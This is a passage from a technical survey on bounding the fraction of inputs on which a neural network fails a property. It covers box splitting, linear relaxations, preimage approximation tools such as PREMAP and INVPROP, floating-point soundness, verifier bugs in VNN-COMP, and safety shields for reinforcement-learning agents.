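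The competition gives a rough idea of how much this matters on larger networks. α,β-CROWN came first, proving 1,982 properties in the main track. SuperSimple, a teaching baseline that uses linear bounds but never splits, proved 544. Agate, an unfinished tool that uses interval propagation and splits the input space much as ProVe does, proved 254. The comparison isn't quite fair to Agate, which entered 18 benchmarks while α,β-CROWN entered 24. Many of the benchmarks also have hundreds or thousands of inputs, too many for splitting the input space to help.

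On larger networks, the leading verifiers tend to split on neurons instead, treating "this ReLU is on" and "this ReLU is off" as separate cases. This divides the input space into polytopes, whose volumes are much harder to compute than those of boxes. A simple solution is to have the outer program split the input space into boxes and let the verifier split on neurons inside each box, as long as the verifier returns one answer for the whole box.

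With more than a few inputs, the choice of which one to cut also matters. Halving every input turns one box into 32 with five inputs and 1,024 with ten, so programs normally cut one input at a time. Corsi and colleagues (2020) cut at random and found that cutting the biggest piece first was not significantly better. PyRAT's ReCIPH heuristic chooses the input using coefficients that relate inputs to outputs.

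The best cut depends on the propagation method as well as the network. In the safe box of the n = 4 grid, x1 has no influence on the output, and with linear bounds there is no reason to cut it. But with interval propagation, the range is too wide only because of the box's width in x1. Cutting only x2 would leave an unsettled strip along the top of the box, half as high as the box is wide in x1. No finite number of cuts can settle the entire box, because any piece that touches the line x2 = 0.75 gets a range that extends past 1.5.

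Linear bounds can also rule out part of a box without splitting it. A ReLU's output is never below zero or below its input, and applying this to ReLU(x1 − x2) gives y ≤ x1 + x2 and y ≤ 2·x2 everywhere. An output above 1.5 therefore requires x2 to exceed 0.75 and, since x2 is at most 1, x1 to exceed 0.5. These conditions define the 12.5% box found by hand earlier. Interval propagation doesn't reach that bound even on the 8-by-8 grid.

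Several recent verifiers use this idea. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN that removes the parts of a box already proved safe. Its developers claim that it cuts running time by more than half on one family of control problems. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, repeatedly tightens an enclosure around the set of unsafe inputs. It does this to reach a yes/no verdict sooner, but the enclosure can also be used to compute a sound upper bound on the failing fraction.

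### Runs that stall or run out of memory

Once the boxes are small enough to follow the edge of the failing set, halving each box along every input should roughly halve the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Until then, the gap may hardly shrink. In 2020 Corsi and colleagues ran Neurify on one network's entire input area and got an output range 11 units wide, while the outputs from ten million sampled inputs spanned only 0.0091. When ranges are a thousand times too wide, a program can split boxes for many rounds without proving that any box is entirely safe or entirely failing.

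A gap that shrinks at first and then levels off has a different cause. Suppose someone adds a final step to the example network that caps the output at 1.5:

z = y − ReLU(y − 1.5).

The property that z is at most 1.5 now holds everywhere, so the failing fraction is zero. But interval propagation treats y and ReLU(y − 1.5) as independent, so its range for z extends slightly above 1.5 wherever y exceeds 1.5. Smaller boxes reduce this excess but never remove it. However long the program runs, the lower bound stays at zero and the upper bound never falls below 9.375%, which is correct but useless. Linear bounds solve the problem inside the capped area because the two copies of y cancel.

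To find out why a run has stalled, one can check a random sample of the undecided boxes with a complete verifier. If most are wholly safe or wholly failing, the ranges are too wide and a tighter method will help. If most are mixed, only more splitting will help, and the growth rate for the number of inputs shows whether that is feasible.

Memory often runs out before time does. A box with five inputs takes 40 bytes in single precision, so a GPU with 24 GB, the size available to the 2026 competitors, holds at most 600 million boxes. If the number of undecided boxes grows 16-fold each time the program halves every input range, a program that starts with a single undecided box fills the memory in the eighth round. Jaulin and Walter avoid this by finishing one branch before starting the next, and they report that the list of waiting boxes stays surprisingly short. However, if the run is interrupted,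 it may have examined one corner in great detail and left the rest untouched, which gives poor bounds. Splitting the largest undecided boxes first gives the best bounds at any moment but needs the most memory. With either order, the program can save memory by discarding settled boxes if the user wants only the volumes.

Complete verifiers take far longer on some boxes than on others. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six image classifiers in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the properties for one network. A box that times out must count as undecided. A program that skips such boxes, or loses some when it runs out of memory, may report an upper bound that is too low. This error can be caught by checking that the safe, failing and undecided volumes add up to the volume of the region.

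### Rounding errors and bugs

The proof that the bounds hold assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round nearly every result. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which evaluates to 0 in double precision when computed from left to right with rounding down. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1. Rounding can affect a bound on the failing fraction by making an output range too narrow, by making the deployed network behave differently from the one the verifier analysed, or by introducing errors into the sum of the volumes.

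Verifiers can keep their output ranges sound despite floating-point rounding by always rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but in the 2026 report they limit this claim to runs on a CPU, not a GPU. Many other verifiers come with no such claim. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this is a practical weakness. Their systematic search found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness proofs. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

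Even if the verifier rounds carefully, its bounds may not hold for the deployed network, which may run on other hardware that adds the same numbers in a different order. *TAO* (2025) notes that a proof about real numbers can certify a network that fails when run in floating point. If outputs can differ by at most 0.0001 between machines, the program should use that as a safety margin, labeling a box safe only if its output range ends at least 0.0001 below the limit, and failing only if the range starts at least 0.0001 above it. This leaves slightly more boxes undecided.

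Rounding error in the sum of the box volumes is easy to overlook. After six halvings of each of five inputs, a box has a volume of 2^−30, or about 9 × 10^−10 of the region. Near 0.1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 7 × 10^−9 apart, so adding such a box to a running total of 0.1 changes nothing. A program could add millions of undecided boxes without raising its upper bound. Counting the boxes at each depth as whole numbers avoids the error, because every box at a given depth has the same volume. When the bounds are printed, the lower one should be rounded down and the upper one up. The exact interval bounds for n = 8 are 0.046875 and 0.140625, and ordinary rounding to 0.0469 and 0.1406 makes the lower bound slightly too high and the upper bound slightly too low.

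Bugs can be a more serious problem than rounding. The 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, but eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. Vibecheck gave none and came second overall. Its developers built it in two months using an AI coding assistant.

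These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, which matter less than false proofs when bounding the failing fraction. If a verifier wrongly reports that a box contains a failing input, the box stays undecided. A false proof is much worse, because it wrongly removes an entire box from the upper bound if it labels the box safe, or adds it to the lower bound if it labels the box failing. Ladner and colleagues don't say how many of the incorrect answers were false proofs.

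Some tools are unsound by design. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, samples the network, searches for its highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, which came fifth, normally gives proofs but also has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. It helps to check which mode a verifier runs in before using it to label boxes.

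Test problems with known answers can expose bugs. The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 networks built from logical formulas. Half of the formulas have a solution and half don't, so the organisers know in advance which properties are false. The networks reject any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1 in every coordinate, so any failing inputs are isolated corners of the input cube and have no volume. This makes the networks a demanding test for a box-splitting program, which must never label a box safe if it contains a failing corner, even though the failing fraction is always zero.

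Random sampling can check a finished run with little computation. If it finds a failing input well inside a box labelled safe, or a safe input well inside one labelled failing, there is a bug. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, similarly compares sampled outputs with its computed ranges. Sampling can't prove that the labels are right, however, because it could miss a small failing area.

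Proof checking provides stronger evidence. The verifier writes out a proof of each "holds" answer, and a separate, simpler program checks it. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Box splitting with interval propagation suits this approach because the list of boxes and their labels already serves as the proof. Regardless of how the original program chose its cuts, a checker can propagate each settled box again using exact fractions, confirm that the boxes cover the region without overlapping, and add up the volumes.

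## Choosing the shapes: boxes, polytopes and their volumes

The failing set of a ReLU network can consist of billions of pieces, so most methods replace it with a simpler set that either contains it or lies inside it. The replacement's volume should be easy to compute, and testing whether an input belongs to it should be quick. It also helps if its pieces don't overlap, because their volumes can then be added up. Boxes do well on all three criteria but fit slanted edges badly. Shapes with slanted faces fit better, but their volumes are harder to compute.

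### Fitting one shape to the example

The two triangles found earlier together form a four-sided figure with corners (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0.75) and (1, 1).

The two boxes given earlier are the best possible fits. The outer box, with area 0.125, touches the figure on all four sides. If a box inside the figure reaches down to x2 = b, the slanted edge keeps its left side at or to the right of x1 = 1.5 − b, so its area is at most (b − 0.5)(1 − b). This bound is largest at b = 0.75, where it equals the inner box's area of 0.0625.

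A zonotope is a box that has been stretched and sheared, possibly from a space with more dimensions. Each of its points is a starting corner plus some fraction, from 0 to 1, of each of several fixed vectors called generators. Verifiers often use zonotopes to track a network's values from layer to layer, because a weighted sum turns one zonotope into another without loss. But a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, and failing sets usually aren't. In the example, the largest zonotope inside the failing set is a hexagon with an area of 0.078125, which leaves out two small corner triangles. The smallest zonotope containing the set has an area of 0.125, so it is no better than the box.

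A polytope can have any number of faces, slanted in any direction. Here, one polytope matches the failing set exactly, but only because the set is convex (it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). A failing set with a dent or several separate parts needs more than one polytope.

| | Box | Zonotope | Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest area around the failing set | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.09375 |
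| Largest area inside it | 0.0625 | 0.078125 | 0.09375 |
| Testing whether an input belongs | Two comparisons per input variable | A small optimisation problem | One weighted sum per face |
| Computing the volume | Multiply the widths | One determinant for each choice of d generators | Find the corners and cut into simplices |
| Overlap of two such shapes | A box | Usually not a zonotope | A polytope |

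The volume of a zonotope can be computed from its generators. The hexagon's generators are (0.25, 0), (0, 0.125) and (−0.125, 0.125). Each pair spans a parallelogram, and the hexagon's area is the sum of the three parallelograms' areas, 1/32 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 5/64 = 0.078125. With ten inputs and 40 generators, the same formula has about 848 million terms. For a polytope, software usually finds all the corners and cuts the shape into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles. With a dozen inputs, a box with one slanted cut can have thousands of corners, and exact volumes are hard to compute in general.

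Overlaps matter more for lower bounds than for upper bounds. Suppose a program finds two boxes inside the failing set, one with both inputs above 0.75 and one with x1 above 0.625 and x2 above 0.875. Their areas, 0.0625 and 0.046875, add up to 0.109375, which is more than the true failing fraction and so is not a valid lower bound. The boxes share an area of 0.03125, and subtracting it gives a valid lower bound of 0.078125. When boxes together contain the failing set, counting an overlap twice only loosens the upper bound. Correcting for overlaps among many shapes takes a lot of work, since 20 shapes have more than a million possible combinations. The usual solution is to divide the input region into separate parts and fit one shape within each.

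### Enclosing shapes with more inputs

A single enclosing box can fit tolerably with two inputs but be useless with ten. A disc fills 78.5% of the smallest square around it. A ball fills 52.4% of its box in three dimensions, 16.4% in five, and only 0.25% in ten. If the failing set were a ten-dimensional ball that just touched the sides of the region, the enclosing box would give an upper bound of 100%, about 400 times too high. Boxes inside the ball also fit poorly in high dimensions. The largest one fills 63.7% of the disc but only 0.4% of the ten-dimensional ball.

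Failing sets of ReLU networks have flat faces, which boxes can fit less well than round ones. If a network fails in one corner of the region, beyond a slanted plane that cuts equal lengths off the edges that meet there, a single polytope describes the failing set exactly, but an enclosing box can be far too large. With two inputs, the failing set is a triangle that fills half its enclosing box. With d inputs, it fills 1/d! of the box, which is less than 1% for five inputs and about one part in 3.6 million for ten.

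Many small boxes can improve a poor fit, because only the boxes along the edge of the set include space outside it. With many inputs, however, the bound improves slowly as the boxes shrink. For the ten-dimensional ball, cutting the region in half along every input gives 1,024 boxes, all of which contain part of the ball, so the bound stays at 100%. Cutting each input into quarters gives about a million boxes, of which 180,224 contain part of the ball, and the bound falls to 17.2%. Cutting each input into eighths gives about a billion boxes, of which 34 million contain part of the ball, and the bound falls to 3.2%, which is still more than ten times the true value.

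When the faces of the failing set are flat, covering it takes far fewer polytopes than boxes. A single polytope describes the failing set exactly in any region where no ReLU switches, so a program needs smaller pieces only where a ReLU switches near the edge of the set.

### Turning linear bounds into polytopes

Linear relaxation produces these polytopes without listing the network's linear pieces. Suppose that the value z entering a ReLU lies between l and u over some part of the region, with l below zero and u above. Then

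α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for every α from 0 to 1. The right-hand side is the straight line through the ReLU's values at both ends of the interval. Replacing each ReLU with one of these bounds, layer by layer, gives the linear bounds on the output described in the previous section.

On the whole unit square, the example's first ReLU is always on, and x1 − x2 runs from −1 to 1. The lower bound on the second ReLU therefore gives

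y ≤ x1 + x2 − α·(x1 − x2).

The output is acceptable wherever the right-hand side is at most 1.5. The remaining inputs form a polytope that contains the failing set. With α = 0, this is the triangle x1 + x2 > 1.5, which has area 0.125. With α = 0.5 the area is 0.167, and with α = 1 the polytope is the strip x2 > 0.75, which has area 0.25. For α up to 0.5, the area is 0.125/(1 − α²), so a search for the best single polytope returns α = 0.

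The box and the triangle have the same area, but the triangle can be improved with almost no extra computation. All these bounds hold at once, so a failing input must satisfy both x1 + x2 > 1.5 and x2 > 0.75, and these two constraints define the failing set exactly. In the previous section, we kept only a box around this set.

For an inner region, the program has to replace ReLU(x1 − x2) with its upper line, (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. This gives

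y ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5,

and the right-hand side exceeds 1.5 only if x1 + 3·x2 > 4. No point of the square satisfies this, so the inner region has area 0 and the lower bound on the failing fraction is useless.

Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 makes the second ReLU linear on each side, so both bounds are exact and the program gets the two triangles with areas 1/32 and 1/16. Splitting on an input also helps, but less. Halving the range of x1 raises the inner area from 0 to 0.025, and halving the range of x2 instead raises it to about 0.016.

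The volume of such a piece is easier to compute than that of a general polytope. If the property has one output inequality and the part of the region is a box, each piece is a box cut by a single plane. After rescaling, it is the unit cube cut by a plane a·x = t. Reversing some inputs makes every weight in a positive (an input with weight zero can be dropped). The volume on the side a·x ≤ t is then

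(1 / (d!·a1·…·ad)) · Σ (−1)^|v| · max(0, t − a·v)^d

where v runs over the 2^d corners of the cube and |v| is the number of ones in v. For x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5, the sum is 1.5² − 2·0.5² = 1.75, and half of this is 0.875, which leaves 0.125 above the line. With eight inputs, each piece needs only 256 terms. Large positive and negative terms can nearly cancel, so a program should use exact fractions here.

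### Approximating a set of inputs from inside

Papers on neural networks usually call set inversion "preimage" computation. The failing set is the preimage of the unacceptable outputs, and the safe set is the preimage of the acceptable ones. Zhang and colleagues (2023) use linear bounds to build an under-approximation of the safe set. Any input outside this under-approximation might fail, so the fraction of the region outside it is an upper bound on the failing fraction.

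The algorithm works as follows.

1. For each inequality that an acceptable output must satisfy, compute a linear lower bound over the region. The inputs at which all these bounds are satisfied form a polytope inside the safe set.
2. Adjust the α values to make the polytope as large as possible.
3. Pick the part of the region where the gap between the safe set and its polytope is largest, and split it in two.
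4. Fit a new polytope in each half, and return to step 3 until the total volume reaches a target or the program has used up its allowed number of splits.

Because the parts never overlap, the program can stop at any time and add up the volumes it has.

Step 2 uses random points to estimate the size of the polytope, since an exact calculation at every adjustment would take too long. Gradient-based optimisation cannot use a plain count of the points inside the polytope, because a small change in α usually leaves the count unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 as a point moves from outside the polytope to inside. An unlucky sample can make the polytope smaller than necessary but not unsound, because every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

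In step 3 the program can split on an input or on a neuron. For an input split, it tries each input and keeps the one that gives the largest total volume. In the example, it would choose x1, which gives a volume of 0.025 rather than 0.016. Trying every input is practical with a handful of inputs but not with hundreds. For a neuron split, the program picks the ReLU that divides the sampled points most evenly between "on" and "off".

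Once the sampled volume reaches the required proportion, the 2023 algorithm computes the exact volume of every polytope. If this also reaches the proportion, the property is proven; otherwise the algorithm continues splitting. In one test, a network assigns points in a square to four parking lots and must choose the right lot on at least 95% of one lot's area. Two polytopes took less than a second to compute and covered exactly 95.2%, so at most 4.8% of the area can fail. In another test, a small network called VCAS advises pilots on vertical collision avoidance, and the required proportion was 90%. Six polytopes covered 90.8% after 5.6 seconds, so at most 9.2% can fail.

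The volumes in these tests come from Qhull, a convex hull program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so the "exact" values have no sampling error but can have rounding error. The margins of 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points are large compared with ordinary rounding error, but a result that met its threshold only in the last digit would need to be computed with exact fractions.

### PREMAP and its experiments

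*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to over-approximations, which use linear upper bounds and minimise the volume instead. Early inner polytopes are often empty, as in the example, and may stay empty whichever input the program cuts, so their volume can't be used to choose between cuts. *PREMAP* therefore scores each cut by how close the sampled points come to satisfying the bounds. On three control tasks, this reduced the number of polytopes by 43.6% on average and the running time by 51.0% for under-approximations, with similar reductions for over-approximations.

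The other main change is in how PREMAP uses neuron splits. A split fixes the sign of the neuron's value z on each side, but the older method used this only to make that one ReLU exact. On the side where z ≤ 0, adding β·z to a lower bound on the output cannot raise the bound for any β ≥ 0, so it stays valid. PREMAP chooses β, a Lagrange multiplier, to make the polytope larger.

Splitting on a neuron can make the result unsound. In the first layer, a ReLU switches along a flat plane, but in deeper layers it switches along a bent surface, which can't be the face of a polytope. Zhang and colleagues replace this surface with a plane and note that any plane between the neuron's linear lower and upper bounds keeps the pieces disjoint. However, some inputs can then fall in the piece whose formula treats the neuron as on when it is off, and the bound may be wrong for them. A cautious under-approximation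 would leave out the inputs between the two bounding planes, and a cautious over-approximation would include them in both pieces.

The experiments measure quality by the coverage ratio, which is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage. In the example, the enclosing box has a coverage ratio of 1.33 and the enclosed box 0.67. The table gives the number of polytopes and the time PREMAP took to reach its target coverage ratios. For the first two tasks, the targets were 0.90 for enclosed approximations and 1.10 for enclosing ones. For the other tasks, they were 0.75 and 1.25. For the control tasks, the table shows the largest region tested.

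| Task | Varying inputs | Hidden layers | From inside | From outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (average) | 2 | 1 × 20 | 4 in 1.1 s | 4 in 1.1 s |
| VCAS (average of nine networks) | 3 | 1 × 21 | 15 in 10.8 s | 1 in 1.0 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 2 × 64 | 66 in 31 s | 22 in 11 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 2 × 64 | 97 in 76 s | 90 in 72 s |
| Steering one aircraft to join another | 8 | 2 × 256 | 677 in 590 s | 43 in 42 s |

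Over-approximations usually needed fewer polytopes than under-approximations. Zhang and colleagues explain that the sides of each subregion already help to enclose the preimage from outside, whereas an inner polytope has to satisfy stricter conditions.

They also ran an earlier method that computes the preimage exactly. It took about 53 minutes per property on the parking network and 106 minutes on average on the VCAS networks. PREMAP was thousands of times faster on parking, but exact methods in general need not be so slow there. A network with two inputs and one layer of 20 neurons has at most 211 linear pieces, which an efficient program could list in well under a second. The control networks are a better test, and the exact method could not finish on them.

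A coverage ratio alone does not bound the failing fraction, because the bound also depends on which set is approximated and how large that set is. Suppose 2% of a region fails. An over-approximation of the failing set with a coverage of 1.25 gives an upper bound of 2.5%. An under-approximation of the safe set with a coverage of 0.75 contains only 73.5% of the region, so the upper bound is 26.5%. When failures are rare, it is therefore better to approximate the failing set directly and to set the precision relative to its size.

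With a single output inequality, the two approaches use the same plane in each part and so produce the same polytopes. They differ when a property has several inequalities, for example when one action must score higher than three others. The safe set then contains the inputs that satisfy all of the inequalities, while the failing set is the union of the regions where each rival scores higher. These regions can overlap, so adding up their enclosing volumes may count some inputs more than once, but the total is still a sound upper bound.

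Image classifiers are much harder. Zhang and colleagues used a network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The region contained all images in which each pixel differs from a given image by at most a set amount, and the target was to cover 75% of the correctly classified part. At a maximum change of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, the Lagrange multipliers reduced the number of polytopes from 247 to 40 and the time from 131 to 29 seconds. At 0.09, the method without multipliers covered only 16.5% before reaching its limit on splits, while the method with them covered 75.1%. The multipliers made no difference to over-approximations, where the optimiser left them close to zero.

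In a patch attack, the pixels in a small rectangle can take any value and the others stay fixed. PREMAP covered 86.1% of the correctly classified part of the input region for a 7 × 7 patch in the corner, but only 42.7% for a 4 × 4 patch in the centre, using 678 polytopes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels influence more neurons, so more ReLUs can switch on or off.

### Enclosing a preimage with half-spaces

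Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, bound the failing set only from outside. Their method, INVPROP, chooses a direction c and computes a lower bound on c·x over all inputs x with an unacceptable output. The failing set then lies on one side of the plane where c·x equals that bound, and repeating this for many directions gives a polytope that contains it. The bound doesn't have to be the true minimum, since a smaller value only moves the plane outwards.

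INVPROP also uses the condition on the output to tighten the ranges of the neurons inside the network. In the example, an output above 1.5 requires x1 + x2 to exceed 1.5, although this sum ranges from 0 to 2 over the whole square. Both inputs must then exceed 0.5, so x1 − x2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of −1 and 1. The narrower range gives a tighter relaxation of the second ReLU, which can narrow the input ranges further. Ordinary bound propagation goes through the layers in order, so it cannot use a condition on the output.

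Kotha and colleagues tested this on a controller for an object moving along a line, whose state is a position and a speed. The task was to enclose all states from which the controller would reach an obstacle ten steps later. With 40 directions and no splitting, INVPROP took 18 seconds to produce a polytope 1.46 times as large as the true set. An earlier method took 43 seconds and produced an enclosure about 4,000 times as large as the true set.

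Another of their experiments shows when it is worth using several shapes. The network has two inputs and decides whether a point resembles its training data, and the set to enclose isn't convex. Kotha and colleagues compared three enclosures:

| Method | Shapes | Size relative to the true set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation in each direction | 1 | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP | 1 | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
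| INVPROP after cutting the region into quarters | 4 | 1.14 | 12 s |

The single shape was 47% too large even with exact optimisation, because a convex shape cannot follow a dent. Four shapes with looser bounds fit better and took less than a hundredth of the time to compute.

For problems with many inputs, Kotha and colleagues expect INVPROP to work best with boxes, which need only two planes per input, and to work poorly with shapes such as spheres. If INVPROP tightens every layer, its computation grows with the square of the network's depth, whereas PREMAP's grows in proportion to the depth. In PREMAP's tests on the aircraft-joining task, a later version of INVPROP took 361 seconds to produce 205 polytopes with a coverage ratio of 1.88, and PREMAP took 9 seconds to produce 13 with a ratio of 1.23. On the pole-balancing task, INVPROP was much slower but achieved a tighter ratio, 1.12 against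 PREMAP's 1.24. Zhang and colleagues propose combining PREMAP's splitting with INVPROP's tightening of neuron ranges.

### When the volume is itself an estimate

Preimage methods use random points for several purposes, most of which do not affect the guarantee. The points help choose α, which part to split next and where to split it. A poor sample here makes the method slower or less precise, but the polytopes remain sound. The coverage ratios are also estimates. Kotha and colleagues estimated both volumes from a million points and call this a heuristic. These ratios describe how well a method performed in an experiment and are not part of any proof.

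The guarantee is lost if the program also estimates the final volume from a sample. The 2023 algorithm avoids this with its exact check, but the version printed in the PREMAP paper returns "True" as soon as the estimated volume reaches the threshold. The soundness proof assumes that the program compares the exact volume, so the printed algorithm can declare a false property proven. If the polytopes cover 89.5% of a region and the threshold is 90%, an estimate from 1,000 random points would reach the threshold about 30% of the time. The algorithm repeats the check after every split, which gives it more chances to stop because of an overestimate. The paper reports a proportion of 90.0% for both the pole-balancing and the landing task, exactly at the threshold, so the guarantee for these results depends on whether the program used exact or estimated volumes.

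A tighter polytope gives a less reliable upper bound if the program reports the raw estimate of its volume. In the example, the triangle x1 + x2 > 1.5 has an area of 0.125, while the true failing fraction is 0.09375. An estimate of the triangle's area from 1,000 points would fall below the true fraction only about once in 1,100 runs. Adding the condition x2 > 0.75 makes the polytope exact, so an estimate of its area falls below the true fraction about half the time.

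A statistical margin can turn the estimate into a randomised bound, but the program has to draw new points for this because it tuned α on the old ones. Running the network on the same number of random inputs would bound the failing fraction directly, with the same kind of randomised bound, usually a tighter one, and without polytopes. If the volume is only an estimate, the polytopes are worth building for other reasons. A shield, for example, requires a set that is certain to contain every failing input, whether or not its volume is known.

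For the digit classifier at a maximum pixel change of 0.04, α,β-CROWN could not decide within its time limit whether the network classified every image in the region correctly. PREMAP produced two polytopes in three seconds, and their estimated coverage of the region was 100%. This estimate does not prove that the network classifies every image correctly. If 10,000 random points all fall inside the polytopes, the uncovered share could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, and the network could misclassify some of the images in it.

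More recent methods give explicitly probabilistic answers. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) presents PREMAP2, which reports confidence intervals for the volumes and also handles convolutional networks, the standard type for images. It runs at least ten times as fast as PREMAP on control tasks and finishes within the time limit three times as often on the harder patch attacks. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), Marzari, Bicego and colleagues also use random points to determine the shapes. Their method, RF-ProVe, trains many randomised decision trees, which divide the input space by comparing inputs with thresholds. It uses the trees to propose regions where the property holds, then refines these regions with further samples. It guarantees, with high confidence, the purity of each region (the share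 of it that has the property) and the coverage of all regions together. An almost pure region can still contain inputs without the property, so even its exact volume would not be a sound lower bound.

A program that must report a sound number should choose its shapes with the volume calculation in mind from the start. With up to about 20 inputs and one output inequality, it can split on inputs only and use the corner formula for each piece. With several inequalities, it can enclose the failing set by keeping only one inequality in each piece, which makes the piece larger but keeps its volume easy to compute. With hundreds of inputs, a box around each piece may be the only enclosure whose exact volume is practical to compute, and the resulting bound can be close to 100%.

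## Why the upper bound is usually wanted, and how to tell which bound is reported

Engineers usually compute a failing fraction to show that a model fails on no more than some agreed share of its inputs, which requires an upper bound. An upper bound of 2% rules out a failing fraction of 3%, whereas a lower bound of 2% allows any fraction from 2% to 100%.

Before a program has examined any boxes, its lower bound is 0% and its upper bound is 100%, and further computation can only bring them closer together. A developer who wants approval and reports only the lower bound therefore gets the best-looking figure by stopping early. Reporting the upper bound gives the developer a reason to keep going, because stopping early makes the model look worse than it is.

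Suppose the example network, which fails on 9.375% of the unit square, is allowed to fail on at most 10%. On the 8-by-8 grid, interval propagation gave bounds of 4.7% and 14.1%, which don't show whether the network meets the limit. If the program keeps doubling the number of cells per side, the upper bound first drops below 10% at 64 by 64, where it is 9.96%. Until then, a reviewer has to withhold approval even though the network meets the limit.

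An upper bound of zero proves the property, except possibly on a set with no volume. For a rule such as "y must be at most 1.5", it proves the property on the whole square. The network is continuous, so if y exceeded 1.5 at one point of the square, it would also exceed 1.5 at all nearby points, which together have nonzero area.

Single failing points can remain when reaching the limit counts as a failure. If y must be strictly below 2, the example network fails only at the corner (1, 1). The linear bound y ≤ x1 + x2 rules out failures everywhere else, so the upper bound on the failing fraction is zero even though the property is false. A box-splitting program that includes the edges of its boxes would not report zero, because it can never decide the box at the corner, however small. Rules about which action scores highest have the same problem if a tie counts as a failure.

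### Guards that catch every failing input

A guard such as a shield takes over when an input lies in a stored set, so it catches every failing input only if that set contains the whole failing set. On the 8-by-8 grid, interval propagation proves that three boxes fail and leaves six undecided. A guard that stores only the three failing boxes misses exactly half of the failing set. If it also stores the six undecided boxes, it catches every failing input, but with inputs spread evenly over the square, one alarm in three comes from a safe input.

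Corsi and colleagues' 2021 paper on ProVe proposed a simple guard that compares the current input with a list of the boxes ProVe found to violate a property. On their robotic arm, one movement turns a joint by 2 degrees and takes about 0.01 seconds. At the low violation rates of their trained networks, searching the whole list took less time than that. At a violation rate of about 12%, it took about 1.02 seconds, roughly a hundred times as long as the movement. A better data structure could avoid most of this delay. The boxes come from repeated halving, so a program can find the right one by following the cuts down from the original region, with one comparison per cut.

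Corsi and colleagues present this guard as a way to guarantee correct behaviour. That guarantee requires the list to include every box that contains a failing input. If ProVe stops while some boxes are undecided, the guard must also treat them as dangerous.

More elaborate shields check each proposed action against a formal safety rule to decide whether to replace it. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested such a shield in Particle World, a simulation in which an agent steers around obstacles. The shield prevented all collisions but made each episode take 31 to 40 times as long, even though it replaced only 5.3% to 11.0% of the actions.

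Their remedy is to run the shield only where the agent isn't proven safe:

1. ε-ProVe, a fast sampling-based method, divides the input region into parts that appear safe and parts that don't.
2. Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, checks each part that appears safe. If it finds a failing input, the part moves to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe parts, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones. This makes it quicker to check whether an input lies in one of them.
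4. While the agent runs, the shield is active only inside the merged parts.

The third step deliberately makes the over-approximation looser. Merging may add safe inputs to the unsafe list but never removes failing ones, so the guarantee still holds. In Particle World, the shield was active 28.6% to 44.5% of the time, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. The saving was substantial, but the shield still ran about three to eight times as often as the full shield had to intervene.

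The second step provides the guarantee but was the slowest, taking between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per agent, compared with four to eight minutes for the first step. ε-ProVe, the method of Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, can't replace this step because it estimates output ranges from samples. These estimates can be too narrow, so a part that appears safe may contain failing inputs. On a second task, robot navigation without a map, Corsi, Amir and colleagues skipped the formal check to save time. The shield was active as little as 1.3% of the time for one agent, but the claim that it catches every failing input is only probabilistic for this task.

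### What over-approximation costs

False alarms become a serious problem when failures are rare. If inputs are evenly spread, and a model fails on 0.01% of them while the stored set covers 1%, 99 out of 100 alarms are false. With the shield described above, a false alarm only uses extra computing time, because the shield checks the action before replacing it. A simpler guard that stops the robot at every alarm would make it stop a hundred times as often as necessary. Even a justified intervention can reduce performance, because a shield's replacement action is safe but not necessarily the best one available.

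The upper bound may also be too loose to use. A single interval propagation over the whole unit square gives an upper bound of 100% for the example network, which is correct but useless. A loose bound can lead people to reject a good model, and more computation doesn't always tighten it. In the earlier example with an output capped at 1.5, the upper bound from interval propagation never fell below 9.375%, although the network had no failures.

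Research on proofs of model accuracy has studied this trade-off between computation and tightness. A proof that a model is right on at least 95% of a finite set of inputs is also a proof that it fails on at most 5%. The simplest such proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact figure, but the proof gets longer as the number of inputs grows. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of how a network computes its answers to look for shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest number from a short list, and compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy.

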